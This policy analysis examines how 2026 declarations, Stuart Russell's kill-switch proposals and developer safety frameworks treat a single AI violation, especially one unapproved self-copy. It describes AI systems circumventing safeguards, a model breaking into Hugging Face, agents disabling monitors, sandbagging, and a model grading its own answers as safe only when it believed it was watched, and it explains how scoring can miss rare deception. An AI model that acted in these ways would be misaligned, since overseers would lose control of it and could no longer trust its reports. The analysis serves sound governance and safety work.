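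The signatories want a finished agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026, but the organizers' plan for that date is more modest. In the FAQ, the organizers hope that by then either the UN General Assembly will consider a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states will issue a joint statement launching them. Governments could therefore do what the organizers planned and still miss the signatories' deadline by years.

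### September 2026: a trigger without a threshold

The first large group of leaders to respond to the incidents of 2026 chose capability as their trigger. On 21 September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal starts from things AI systems had recently done, such as "circumventing testing safeguards". *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa.

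The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The trigger would be a system reaching some level of ability, and the consequence would be a meeting of states, but the institution that would call the meeting does not exist. The appeal is not binding, and as the Hindustan Times notes, it does not specify the thresholds.

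A system that circumvented a safeguard could in principle trigger such a meeting if doing so revealed an ability above a threshold. A system that used ordinary skills to escape a badly secured test might not, however alarming its conduct. The leaders addressed conduct separately, by asking governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

### Paris: a switch and no rule for using it

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a statement signed by both governments and AI companies. The French presidency (Élysée) released it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also contains the full text and a list of signatories. The Dutch list has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the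 United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

Other counts of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, while two weeks later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The declaration stayed open for new endorsements, which probably explains part of the difference. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

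The developers' most concrete promise is to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", during training and internal use as well as after release. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes this as a commitment to shut systems down "when things go awry". That goes further than the declaration, in which the developers do not say when they would have to use these mechanisms. A developer that watched an agent copy itself 50 times and let it continue would therefore not clearly have broken the promise.

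The phrase "within their control" narrows the promise further. This limit is sensible because a company cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. But unapproved replication is dangerous largely because it can put a working copy beyond the developer's reach, and the developers have not promised a way to switch off such a copy.

A single event matters more in the passage on sharing information. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements for sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other "material precursor signals of ...". A precursor signal could be a single harmless event that warns of a harmful one, such as an unapproved copy in a laboratory. However, this wording does not commit the signatories to sharing. They also say they still need to "align on incident classification", so they had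 not yet agreed on which incidents are serious.

The declaration lists loss of control as a risk that a common evaluation framework should address. The signatories cite the September appeal and the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where developers pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The Paris text does not use the word "threshold", but the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. If a national authority prohibited an AI system from making even one unapproved copy of itself, the companies would have promised to obey that rule. The declaration leaves that decision to each country, which the organizers of the Global Call hoped to avoid because they worry that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest.

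CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. CeSIA would have been disappointed by anything short of red lines, but the wording supports its criticism, because the declaration gives auditors and companies useful work but sets no line that anyone could enforce.

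### Bridgetown: a framework to begin discussing

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with an appeal for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as asking states to develop the framework "within the next year", while dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he asked them to "begin discussions" on it. Even on the one-year timeline, the framework would arrive almost a year after the Global Call's deadline.

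The closing declaration is a political appeal by the hosts, not an agreement between states, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The UN had said beforehand that the summit was not meant to produce uniform global rules, and Guterres said he wanted compatible national approaches. The proposed framework would cover safety testing, common standards, transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. None of these components prohibits a behavior, and the accounts of the summit mention no level or count at which a state or company would have to act. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Guterres repeated his call to ban autonomous weapons that choose whom to kill, which would be a red line on what armies may use.

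Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados came closer to a rule about single events. Asked to imagine an AI agent hacking a bank in her country, she said the laboratory behind the agent should pay. She also wants her government to have an emergency switch, and argued that any country buying an AI system should be able to make the right to end its use a condition of purchase. Under her proposal, one hacked bank would be enough to make the laboratory liable, and nobody would need to establish how often the agent hacks banks. The switch would leave the decision to the buyer, who could act after one incident or without giving a reason.

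Macron proposed a different means of enforcement in a video message to the summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris text before they gain access to markets. The Beijing statement similarly links market access to compliance, but the Paris principles contain no red line, so a company could meet Macron's condition without accepting any limit on what its systems do.

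### The United States and China

In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest AI red line that both countries have accepted, and the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite it as proof that rivals can agree on limits. But the agreement restricts what governments may delegate to a machine, so it would not apply to a system that copied itself or misled its developer.

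The 2026 talks were about communication. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A hotline can help after a single event, particularly if one country might mistake a runaway agent for an attack by the other. But a government can use it without conceding that anyone has crossed a red line, and neither a hotline nor a dialogue prohibits anything by itself. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing on the Bridgetown appeal.

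### One unapproved copy in late 2026

The signatories of the Global Call have not committed to any view of the test case, the one unapproved copy in 1,000 runs. Under the organizers' replication example, the developer has probably crossed the line. The example covers development, so the developer cannot object that the copy appeared in a test. The organizers propose a penalty from a national regulator, under a treaty that states have not begun to negotiate.

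The leaders who signed the September appeal would want states to meet only if the copy revealed an ability above a threshold that nobody has set. Under the Bridgetown proposal, the developer or its government would report the copy abroad if it counted as a serious incident. The US–China channel could carry a warning if the second machine were in the other country.

The Paris signatories' commitments are the most relevant to this developer, if it is one of them. It promised to build a shutdown switch, so it should be able to stop the agent. It also acknowledged the value of telling others about serious control incidents and their precursors, but it may decide for itself whether the copy was serious enough to mention. If the second machine belongs to someone else, the switch may stop only the original agent.

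## The case for stopping a system at its first violation

The Paris signatories promised to build shutdown switches but did not specify when they would use them. More than three years earlier, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who co-founded IDAIS, had proposed when to use one. On 25 July 2023 he asked a US Senate subcommittee to require AI systems to have a kill switch that "must be activated if systems break into other computers or replicate ...", according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*. He also asked for systems that break the rules to be recalled.

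### How near Russell came to a count of one

Russell's sentence about the kill switch makes the consequence compulsory and ties it to an act, however well the system behaves the rest of the time. He did not use the word "once", but later in the hearing he described a recall that follows directly from one violation. In his example, a company's system "violates one of the rules and then is recalled" until the company can show that it will never happen again. The transcript from Russell's research center, *AI Regulation* (2023), has "removed" where the official record of his opening statement has "recalled", but the words about the kill switch are the same.

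Russell gives more detail in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), where he argues that a system that "exhibits unacceptable behavior" should leave the market immediately. His examples include self-replication and breaking into other computers. He adds a termination obligation from the 2018 guidelines that the organizers of the Global Call also cite. Providers would have to build a "demonstrably effective mechanism" for terminating a system and activate it when they detect certain conditions, "such as self-replication". The mechanism would also have to terminate any copies the system had made of itself.

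That December, Russell wrote in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI, that systems that cross red lines, including one on self-replication, "should immediately be terminated and removed from the market". The same passage lists the prohibited behaviors and the consequence, which the Oxford and Beijing statements keep apart. For an open-source model, this would apply to every copy, so each would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

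Of the proposals discussed so far, these come closest to an explicit single-instance trigger. Russell did not specify how many violations are needed, whether events in tests count, or who decides that a violation has occurred. A recall can apply only to a product already on the market, but the kill switch could also apply to an agent in a laboratory. He was less strict in his essay *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, which a critic reproduced with comments in *Red Lines* (2025). There he wrote only that a system's operation "might be terminated", either automatically or by a regulator's decision, after monitoring detects a crossing.

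Taken literally, Russell's recall rule would have removed ChatGPT from sale on the day he testified in 2023. He told the senators that ChatGPT had falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of paying bribes, and that systems that defame real people cannot stay on the market. He expected developers to object that preventing such behavior was too hard, and said this was "no excuse."

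### A prohibition with an optional shutdown

Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council were more cautious in an article published in March 2025. They want red lines to have three properties. A line should be clear, so that people can define and measure the behavior. Breaches should be obviously unacceptable, meaning they do severe harm and violate widely shared norms. And the line should be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

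Obvious unacceptability is the strongest support for a single-instance trigger, because if every breach is a severe harm, nobody needs to count breaches before acting. But self-replication doesn't fit this property well, since a copy on a tester's spare machine hurts nobody. The council members object to self-replication because it undermines human control and can amplify harm, particularly if a system evades shutdown, so their concern is mostly about what could happen next.

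Their prohibition on self-replication sets no tolerated number of copies. However, they stress that listing a line does not mean they advocate putting it into regulation. They also admit that some of their nine lines lack one or more of the three properties. For example, countries define defamation differently, and whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows. They say an automated shutdown protocol "can be invoked" after a violation but do not require it, and they warn that overly punitive measures could limit innovation. The article is therefore weak support for a duty to stop a system after one breach, even though Russell contributed to it.

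Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, propose four red lines and do not give a number either. Their red line on oversight prohibits a capability: AI "must not possess the capability to bypass or mislead human oversight mechanisms". The others concern actions against large populations without their consent, changes to the rules that govern infrastructure, and independent research into technologies that endanger humanity. They call for rapid containment as soon as someone detects a failure, but an operator could do this by cutting off the system's network access and leaving it running.

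### Waiting for the second violation

The argument for stopping a system after one violation starts with violations that nobody can undo. If a system copies itself, the developer can delete a copy on its own test machine but may never find one on a stranger's server. That copy can make others while the developer waits to see whether the first violation was a fluke. If the rule allowed two violations before a shutdown, the second and third could happen without the developer noticing.

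Zeng and colleagues divide an AI catastrophe into a triggering event, a system failure, and an escalation into extreme harm. Stopping the system at its first violation would interrupt the sequence before the escalation. They also recommend safeguards that lengthen the time between failure and catastrophe. Where these work, a developer has more time to investigate and less need to stop the system at once.

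If a violation is irreversible, stopping the system afterwards is too late. The critic in *Red Lines* raises this objection to Russell's plan to monitor systems after release, since the first crossing might kill millions of people. A single-instance trigger therefore works best for behavior that people can usually survive the first time but might not survive later. Self-replication and breaking into computers, the two behaviors for which Russell wanted a kill switch, fit this description. Irreversibility is a poor reason to withdraw a system after one false accusation, because a court can order a correction and damages for defamation.

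A rule that stops a system at its first violation also needs a narrow definition, or it will shut systems down over trivial events. If a user asks an agent to back up a server that holds the agent's own model files, the agent copies itself simply by doing what it was asked. Many agents also start extra instances of the same model to divide up a job. Russell's spoken wording, "replicate themselves", could cover both cases. In a later, narrower version quoted by China Daily, he said that AI systems should not replicate "without permission".

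A workable definition might cover only a running copy that is outside the system's intended environment and that nobody responsible for the system has approved. The approval would have to come from someone responsible because, if any user's permission were enough, a criminal could give an agent permission to spread.

Russell's essay, reproduced in *Red Lines*, suggests a way to combine speed with judgment. He wrote that an algorithm that detects violations needs an exact definition, which may cover only some of the behavior that a reasonable person would condemn. A human regulator can apply the reasonable-person standard directly. A monitor could therefore pause a system automatically when it detected any of a narrow set of actions, and a person could then decide whether it was a real violation. If the agent had only backed up a server, the pause might last an hour.

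### One counterexample

Russell puts the burden of proof on developers. He argues in his written testimony that a provider has to show that its system meets the safety criteria before deployment, and "if that's not possible, so be it". In his December statement, he goes further and asks for proofs that systems will not replicate themselves or break into other computers. A single violation would refute such a proof, even if the system had run many times without one.

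The violation also casts doubt on everything else the developer inferred from the same assumptions. Russell's essay gives the example of a nuclear operator who assumes that two tubes will fail independently, which a regulator could question if the same company made both. Similarly, when an AI system does something its developer had supposedly ruled out, at least one assumption was wrong, and until the developer knows which one, it cannot tell what else the system might do. This is a good reason to stop the system and investigate after one violation, even if nobody deserves punishment for it.

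Most developers, though, would claim only that violations are very rare, and one event does not strictly refute that. Russell's favorite comparison, to nuclear power, seems to support them. He told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that the nuclear standard originally allowed one major core accident every 10,000 years, then one in a million years, and now one in 10 million. He praised this as progress, although even the current standard allows some risk of an accident.

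The two positions are compatible if the expected rate of violations determines whether a system may start operating and an actual violation determines whether it may continue. A regulator can license a reactor because its expected accident rate is very low and still close it after an accident. If the accident happened in the reactor's third year, an error in calculating that rate would be a more plausible explanation than bad luck.

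It is harder to decide what to do about behavior that testers provoke. Under the strict standard in Russell's essay, a developer would have to prove that its system will not cross a line "regardless of its input sequence", so a violation provoked by a tester's trick would still count. Russell gives two examples of tricks that anyone who learns them can repeat. He points out in the essay that people got ChatGPT to reproduce large amounts of its training data by asking it to repeat the word "poem" many times. In his written testimony, he says researchers in his group found that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using an unusual but legal style of play.

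Some tests change the system as well as its input. If a version without safeguards copies itself, that does not refute a claim about the product. It would be fairer to count a provoked violation against the product only if a customer or an attacker could also provoke it. This exception hardly applies to open-source models, because their guardrails are "trivially easy" to remove, according to Russell.

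A strict rule could also reward sabotage, because a competitor who found one input that caused a violation could use it to get a rival's product withdrawn. Making the first stop temporary would limit the damage, and investigators could treat the discovery as a security flaw for the developer to fix. But if the developer could not fix it, the competitor's motive would not justify putting the product back on sale.

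### Haggling over a permitted number

A limit of zero is easier to defend than a small allowance, because the regulator doesn't have to explain why a few violations are acceptable. If a system were allowed to make two unapproved copies of itself a year, its developer could respond to a third by arguing that two of them belonged to the same incident, or that three is still few for a system with millions of users. The regulator would then have to explain why two copies are tolerable and three are not.

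David Manheim complains on the forum LessWrong that people keep spelling out dangerous events as red lines and "then they happen." He asks whether some number of people must die before anyone reacts. His frustration is understandable, but a stricter limit would not solve the problem he describes. If people watch systems cross lines and do nothing, the problem is that no one has a duty to act. The fear of bargaining is therefore a better argument for making the consequence automatic than for setting the limit at zero.

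The nuclear standard also shows that a permitted number can become stricter, in this case by a factor of 1,000. Russell attributed the improvement to a real scientific understanding of materials and designs, and told the senators that the equivalent understanding of AI was in its "infant stages". The distinction seems fair, because developers who do not know why their system misbehaved can only guess at an acceptable failure rate, without the calculations that give engineers some basis for choosing one.

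Even with a limit of zero, the developer could dispute whether a violation had occurred. It could deny that files nobody had run were a copy, or claim that it had implicitly approved the transfer. It could also dispute the consequence. At the same Senate hearing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that systems would pass safety tests and then turn out to be unsafe "at least once, and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly". He agreed that there should be a mechanism for "recalling things", but added "or modifying things". A developer given that choice will usually prefer to modify the system.

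### Safer designs or fewer reports

Russell's own main argument for recalls is that they would direct some private AI investment toward safety. He told the senators that start-ups aiming to build general-purpose AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, far more than any government agency could match. He wanted companies to face a recall that could put them out of business, so that they would have to understand how their systems work or, if they couldn't, redesign them until they did. At a London conference that September he also proposed a fine of 10% of annual revenue, saying "It puts the existential risk on the company" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*).

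Other speakers at the conference worried about regulation in general. Taylor reports that David van Weel, a NATO official, expected rules based on current AI to be obsolete within two years. This is a weak objection to behavioral red lines, since a ban on unapproved copying does not depend on how a system works. Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's MI6, warned that countries that made innovation too hard would become dependent on China. That is a stronger objection to a recall by one country, because foreign competitors could keep selling. Russell answers that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, so they should be able to agree on such rules.

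The most serious problem is that a company can avoid penalties by not finding violations. Suppose a system copies itself without approval in one run in 1,000 on average. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 63% chance of seeing this at least once, while one who runs ten has a 1% chance. If one observed copy leads to a recall, the careful developer is far more likely to lose its product, although both systems are equally dangerous. The quality of testing matters too. During the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic, which had worked with leading biosecurity experts for months, with another company that had reportedly used graduate students for the same task.

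A developer that finds a violation may prefer to hide it. Suppose outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering it, and the fine is 10% of revenue whether or not the company reports it. Hiding the violation then costs 2% of revenue on average, compared with 10% for reporting it. To make reporting cheaper through fines alone, the regulator would have to fine companies more than half their revenue for concealment. Waiving the fine for companies that report promptly would be more realistic.

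Waiving fines would leave Russell's trigger intact, because his written texts treat them only as a possible addition to withdrawal. He recognized that reporting has to come first, and he and the other two witnesses supported mandatory reporting when Blumenthal asked about it. But he did not explain how to keep the threat of a recall from discouraging reports. The law could protect employees who disclose violations and require a fixed amount of outside testing, so that companies could not protect themselves by looking less hard for violations.

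The recall itself would still discourage reporting, since a company that depends on one product for its survival has a strong reason to hide anything that could remove it from the market. Companies would be much more willing to report a violation if it led only to a temporary stop. The regulator could require a short pause after any first violation, and reserve long recalls and fines for companies that conceal a violation or cannot explain it. This would weaken the incentive that Russell wanted, because a company could survive an honest mistake, but it would still probably make systems safer than a harsher rule that gave companies a reason not to look for violations.

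A temporary stop needs a condition for restarting. Russell would require the company to demonstrate that the system will "never" repeat the violation, which no number of clean tests can do. For systems that nobody fully understands, his recall might therefore be permanent. It would be more practical to require the developer to identify the cause, correct it and satisfy an outside investigator that the same circumstances no longer produce the violation. Some risk would remain that the system will misbehave in another way.

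### The one unapproved copy

Under the plain wording of Russell's spoken testimony, the developer in the test case must activate the kill switch because the agent replicated itself, regardless of the 999 clean runs. The switch must also terminate the copy on the second machine. If it cannot, the developer has failed to provide the "demonstrably effective mechanism" that Russell's written testimony requires, whatever caused the agent to make the copy.

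It is less clear whether a product built on the same model should be taken off the market. The copy appeared in a test, and the product may have safeguards or permissions that the tested agent lacked. But a developer that had promised the model would never copy itself without approval could no longer rely on that promise, and under Russell's December statement could not release the model without a new proof.

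Under the softer rule, the developer would immediately stop the agent and its copy, and suspend any product that gives the same model similar access. An outside investigator would check whether the copy ran, whether anyone had approved the copying and whether a customer could cause the same behavior. If the tester had told the agent to copy itself, sales could resume quickly. If nobody had, the suspension would last until the developer found and fixed the cause. The developer would pay no fine for reporting the copy, but it could not start run 1,001 until someone outside the company had read the log of the run that produced the copy.

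## Developers' frameworks: thresholds on capability, risk and rate

Russell's rule would stop a system because of something it did, whereas the companies that build the most advanced systems have mostly written rules based on how much harm a model could do once they have added safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 of them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from its models would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution could keep the risk below the thresholds.

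The Seoul text lets companies base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. A company could meet the commitment with a rule against a model making even one unapproved copy of itself, but the text does not require such a rule. The signatories did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

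The number of companies with frontier safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that three developers' policies provide for halting when the developer's protections are too weak for the risks. Protections can be too weak for months while nothing goes wrong, and a model can misbehave even when they are adequate. Under these policies, a single act therefore matters mainly as evidence of whether the protections are adequate.

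### OpenAI: replication as a subject for research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Both thresholds describe what a model can do, so test results count as much as events in public use.

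OpenAI lists self-replication as a research category rather than a tracked one, along with sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests) and undermining safeguards. The company takes these risks seriously but does not yet consider them ready for thresholds, and it commits to studying them and developing tests. Because research categories have no thresholds, a model cannot cross one by copying itself, however many times it does so.

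OpenAI's description of the replication risk is also far more demanding than the Beijing clause. The model would have to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, obtain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which the company measures in thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that copied itself to a tester's spare machine would meet one of these conditions. For sandbagging and undermining safeguards, OpenAI looks for both ability and propensity. A single case of a model hiding a skill from its testers proves the ability but is little evidence of the propensity.

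An act can still matter indirectly. Once a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Part of that argument may be that the model reliably follows instructions, or that monitors would catch it if it did not. A model that copies itself without approval weakens the first claim, and also the second if the monitors missed it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

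On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under version 2, Astra's skill could cross a threshold even if Astra never attacked anyone, while the break-in could count toward a threshold only as evidence of how well the other model can hack.

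OpenAI also published a paper in September on safety cases for training. Developers have mostly discussed safety cases as a condition for release, but a model can also cause harm during training. A safety case depends on stated assumptions, such as that the agent cannot reach any machine outside the test network. One copy on an outside machine would refute that assumption, as it would refute the proofs Russell wanted, and the developer would have to repair the safety case. A single event could therefore matter more under a safety case than under a capability threshold, if the developer must suspend training while making the repair.

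OpenAI has a separate procedure for individual events in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The procedure covers how OpenAI detects, triages, investigates and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it reports them to outsiders. But OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Staff could therefore handle an unapproved copy as an incident without anyone deciding that the model had crossed a threshold.

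### Anthropic: a published argument about overall risk

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set a numerical threshold for self-replication. A model would need stronger protections if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. The threshold measured capability as a success rate on assigned tasks, so a model that copied itself on its own initiative would not have crossed it by doing so.

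The company has since moved away from fixed lines. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it rebuilt the policy around risk reports, in which it publishes its assessment of the dangers from its models. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), of 8 July, has the same main parts: recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety plans, risk reports and rules on governance. Its provisions on external review cover how Anthropic selects reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain.

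Version 3.0 also dropped a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. If an unapproved copy revealed a serious gap in Anthropic's safeguards, the gap would no longer be reason enough to pause. The decision would also depend on how close Anthropic's rivals were, which has no bearing on how dangerous the gap is.

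Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work gives some idea of how observed misbehavior affects a risk judgment. Anthropic combined evidence about the model's goals, its ability to act unnoticed and the monitoring around it, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. If a model made one unapproved copy of itself, assessors using this kind of argument would ask whether the model was pursuing a goal of spreading or had misunderstood its task, whether it could have hidden the copy, and whether the same conditions occur in the product. If the answers were reassuring, the conclusion might not change.

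This method has an advantage over a numerical limit, because a model can pass a test with a rate of one in 1,000 without anyone explaining the one instance. A company that writes a risk report has to address the event, or at least can expect an outside reviewer to ask about it. The weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether the explanation is good enough. A reviewer can embarrass the company by contradicting it in public, but that is a much milder consequence than a recall.

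### Google DeepMind: the ability to act unnoticed

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that the framework is built around critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional mitigations. The company promises both protocols to detect when a model reaches such a level and plans to reduce the risk "when such capability levels are attained".

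Deception appears under two headings in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. One is misuse, which includes harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added this category in version 3.0 to cover models that someone could use to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. As in the AI Office's definition of deception, one success is not enough to qualify, and the concern is people's use of the model rather than the model deceiving its own developer.

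Deception of overseers fits better under the other heading, misalignment, where version 3.1 has a tracked capability level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Stealth means getting around oversight without anyone noticing, and situational awareness means working out one's own circumstances, such as whether a conversation is a test. A model needs both abilities to deceive its developer reliably. But a model that never lies could still reach the level, because it covers these abilities whether or not the model uses them.

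If an agent disables a monitor and nobody notices for a week, that single act is direct evidence of stealth, and the developer should investigate without waiting for more successes. But the act alone doesn't mean the model has reached the level. The monitor may have been badly built, or the agent may have disabled it by accident, so Google DeepMind would still have to judge whether the same model could get past better oversight.

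The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in May 2024, had a separate level for self-replication, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 3.1 no longer has that level, and its levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, stealth and situational awareness, and machine-learning research. If an agent copied itself without approval, the incident would now matter for what it revealed about the agent's abilities in those areas, above all cyberattacks and stealth.

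### xAI: fewer than one lie in two

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026, set the clearest numerical limit on deception. Its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 allowed a model to be deployed only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). The company repeated the limit in the framework that replaced this one in December.

MASK is a benchmark, or standard test, that distinguishes lying from being wrong. A model that says Canberra is in New Zealand may just be mistaken. Testers therefore ask the model a question neutrally, to find out what it believes, and ask again in a scenario that pressures it to say something else, for example as a company's spokesperson with a scandal to hide. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one, the testers count it as a lie. Refusals and evasive replies do not count as lies. *The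 MASK Benchmark*, a summary of the research, mentions 1,000 public scenarios.

On a test of that size, a model could lie 499 times and still meet xAI's condition. That is a loose limit, even compared with the other one in the same framework. xAI required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, so the permitted rate of lying was ten times as high.

MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure, so the limit does not mean that xAI accepted lies in half of all conversations. Most users do not press a chatbot to lie, and it would be unfair to treat the rate as a forecast of ordinary use. But the pressure also makes MASK a poor measure of the behavior that red lines on deception address. In many of its scenarios, the model lies because its instructions push it to, whereas a model that deceives its overseers lies against its developer's wishes.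 The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That may be too harsh, since a model that readily says what it believes to be false gives less reliable reports about itself. Yet a MASK score does not show whether the model concealed an ability during safety tests.

A developer could also get under the limit without making the model much more honest. The MASK researchers found that adding an instruction to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%, though models still lied in many cases. In its December *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) described giving its models such an instruction. If a model's dishonesty rate is slightly above one in two, this instruction might lower it enough to permit release. The instruction is reasonable, but a customer who builds a product on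 the model may replace it.

In April 2026 xAI was still measuring deception as a rate. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines a lie as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true" and refers to a modified version of MASK. During training, another language model rated the severity of undesirable behavior, and xAI reduced the reward accordingly. A single lie therefore led to a small correction to the model during training, not a decision about whether to release it.

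In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer sets a maximum rate of dishonesty and does not mention MASK. In both 2025 versions, the company had said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. It now says that evaluations help determine whether a model has reached a threshold, but that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The June framework therefore contained no number that outsiders could use to check the honesty of Grok 4.6, which the company released on 12 August, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

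The June framework gives more weight to single events in one respect. xAI may run a new evaluation after a serious incident, among other occasions, and may shut a system down temporarily if continued operation would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk". The August 2025 wording was "likelihood of a catastrophic event", so the company can now justify a shutdown on weaker grounds. The framework permits these steps but does not require them. Both versions mention self-replication only as an example of what a model with hacking skills might do, in a passage that describes such scenarios as speculative.

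### Shanghai: yellow and red zones

The framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets the most explicit consequence of any discussed here. Developers must suspend development, deployment or both for a model in the red zone until they have reduced the risk. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. A model in the green zone can be released routinely with monitoring.

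Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the scheme, assigning a model to a zone based on the combination of the environment in which it operates, the source of the threat and the capability that makes harm possible. A yellow line is a concrete scenario in which these could combine to produce harm, and it serves as an early warning. A red line is an "unacceptable outcome" in one passage and an "intolerable threshold" in another. These definitions could classify a single event differently, because a model that harmlessly copies itself inside a laboratory has not produced an unacceptable outcome but might have revealed an intolerable level of ability.

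For self-replication, the researchers look for an agent that deploys a working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, the application code and the software environment they run in. For strategic deception, they test whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure and whether they deliberately underperform to hide what they can do.

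None of the 18 models tested in 2025 crossed a red line. Most were in the green zone for both self-replication and strategic deception, while several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone. A model can enter the yellow zone by showing some ability to replicate, which the Beijing clause of the IDAIS statements prohibits. Under the Shanghai framework, such a model nevertheless stays in use with stronger controls.

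One of the laboratory's experiments shows how a scoring method can obscure individual acts of deception. Researchers gave models a goal of advancing their own capabilities and told them that poor safety judgments could delay this. They then asked the models to grade the safety of their own answers, sometimes with a notice that humans were monitoring and sometimes that nobody was. In one published example, a model had given a user tips for cheating on taxes. When it believed it was being observed, it reasoned that calling the answer safe would serve its goal, and did so, but it graded the same answer unsafe when it believed it was unobserved.

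On its own, that looks like a clear case of a system misleading its overseers, but the researchers score the difference between how often, on average, a model calls its answers safe when monitored and how often it does so when unmonitored. If the monitored rate is no higher, the model gets a perfect score, so a model that raises its grade on one question and lowers it on two others when monitored would appear entirely honest. The method cannot detect a rare deception, though it is reasonable for detecting a general tendency, since models are inconsistent for many innocent reasons.

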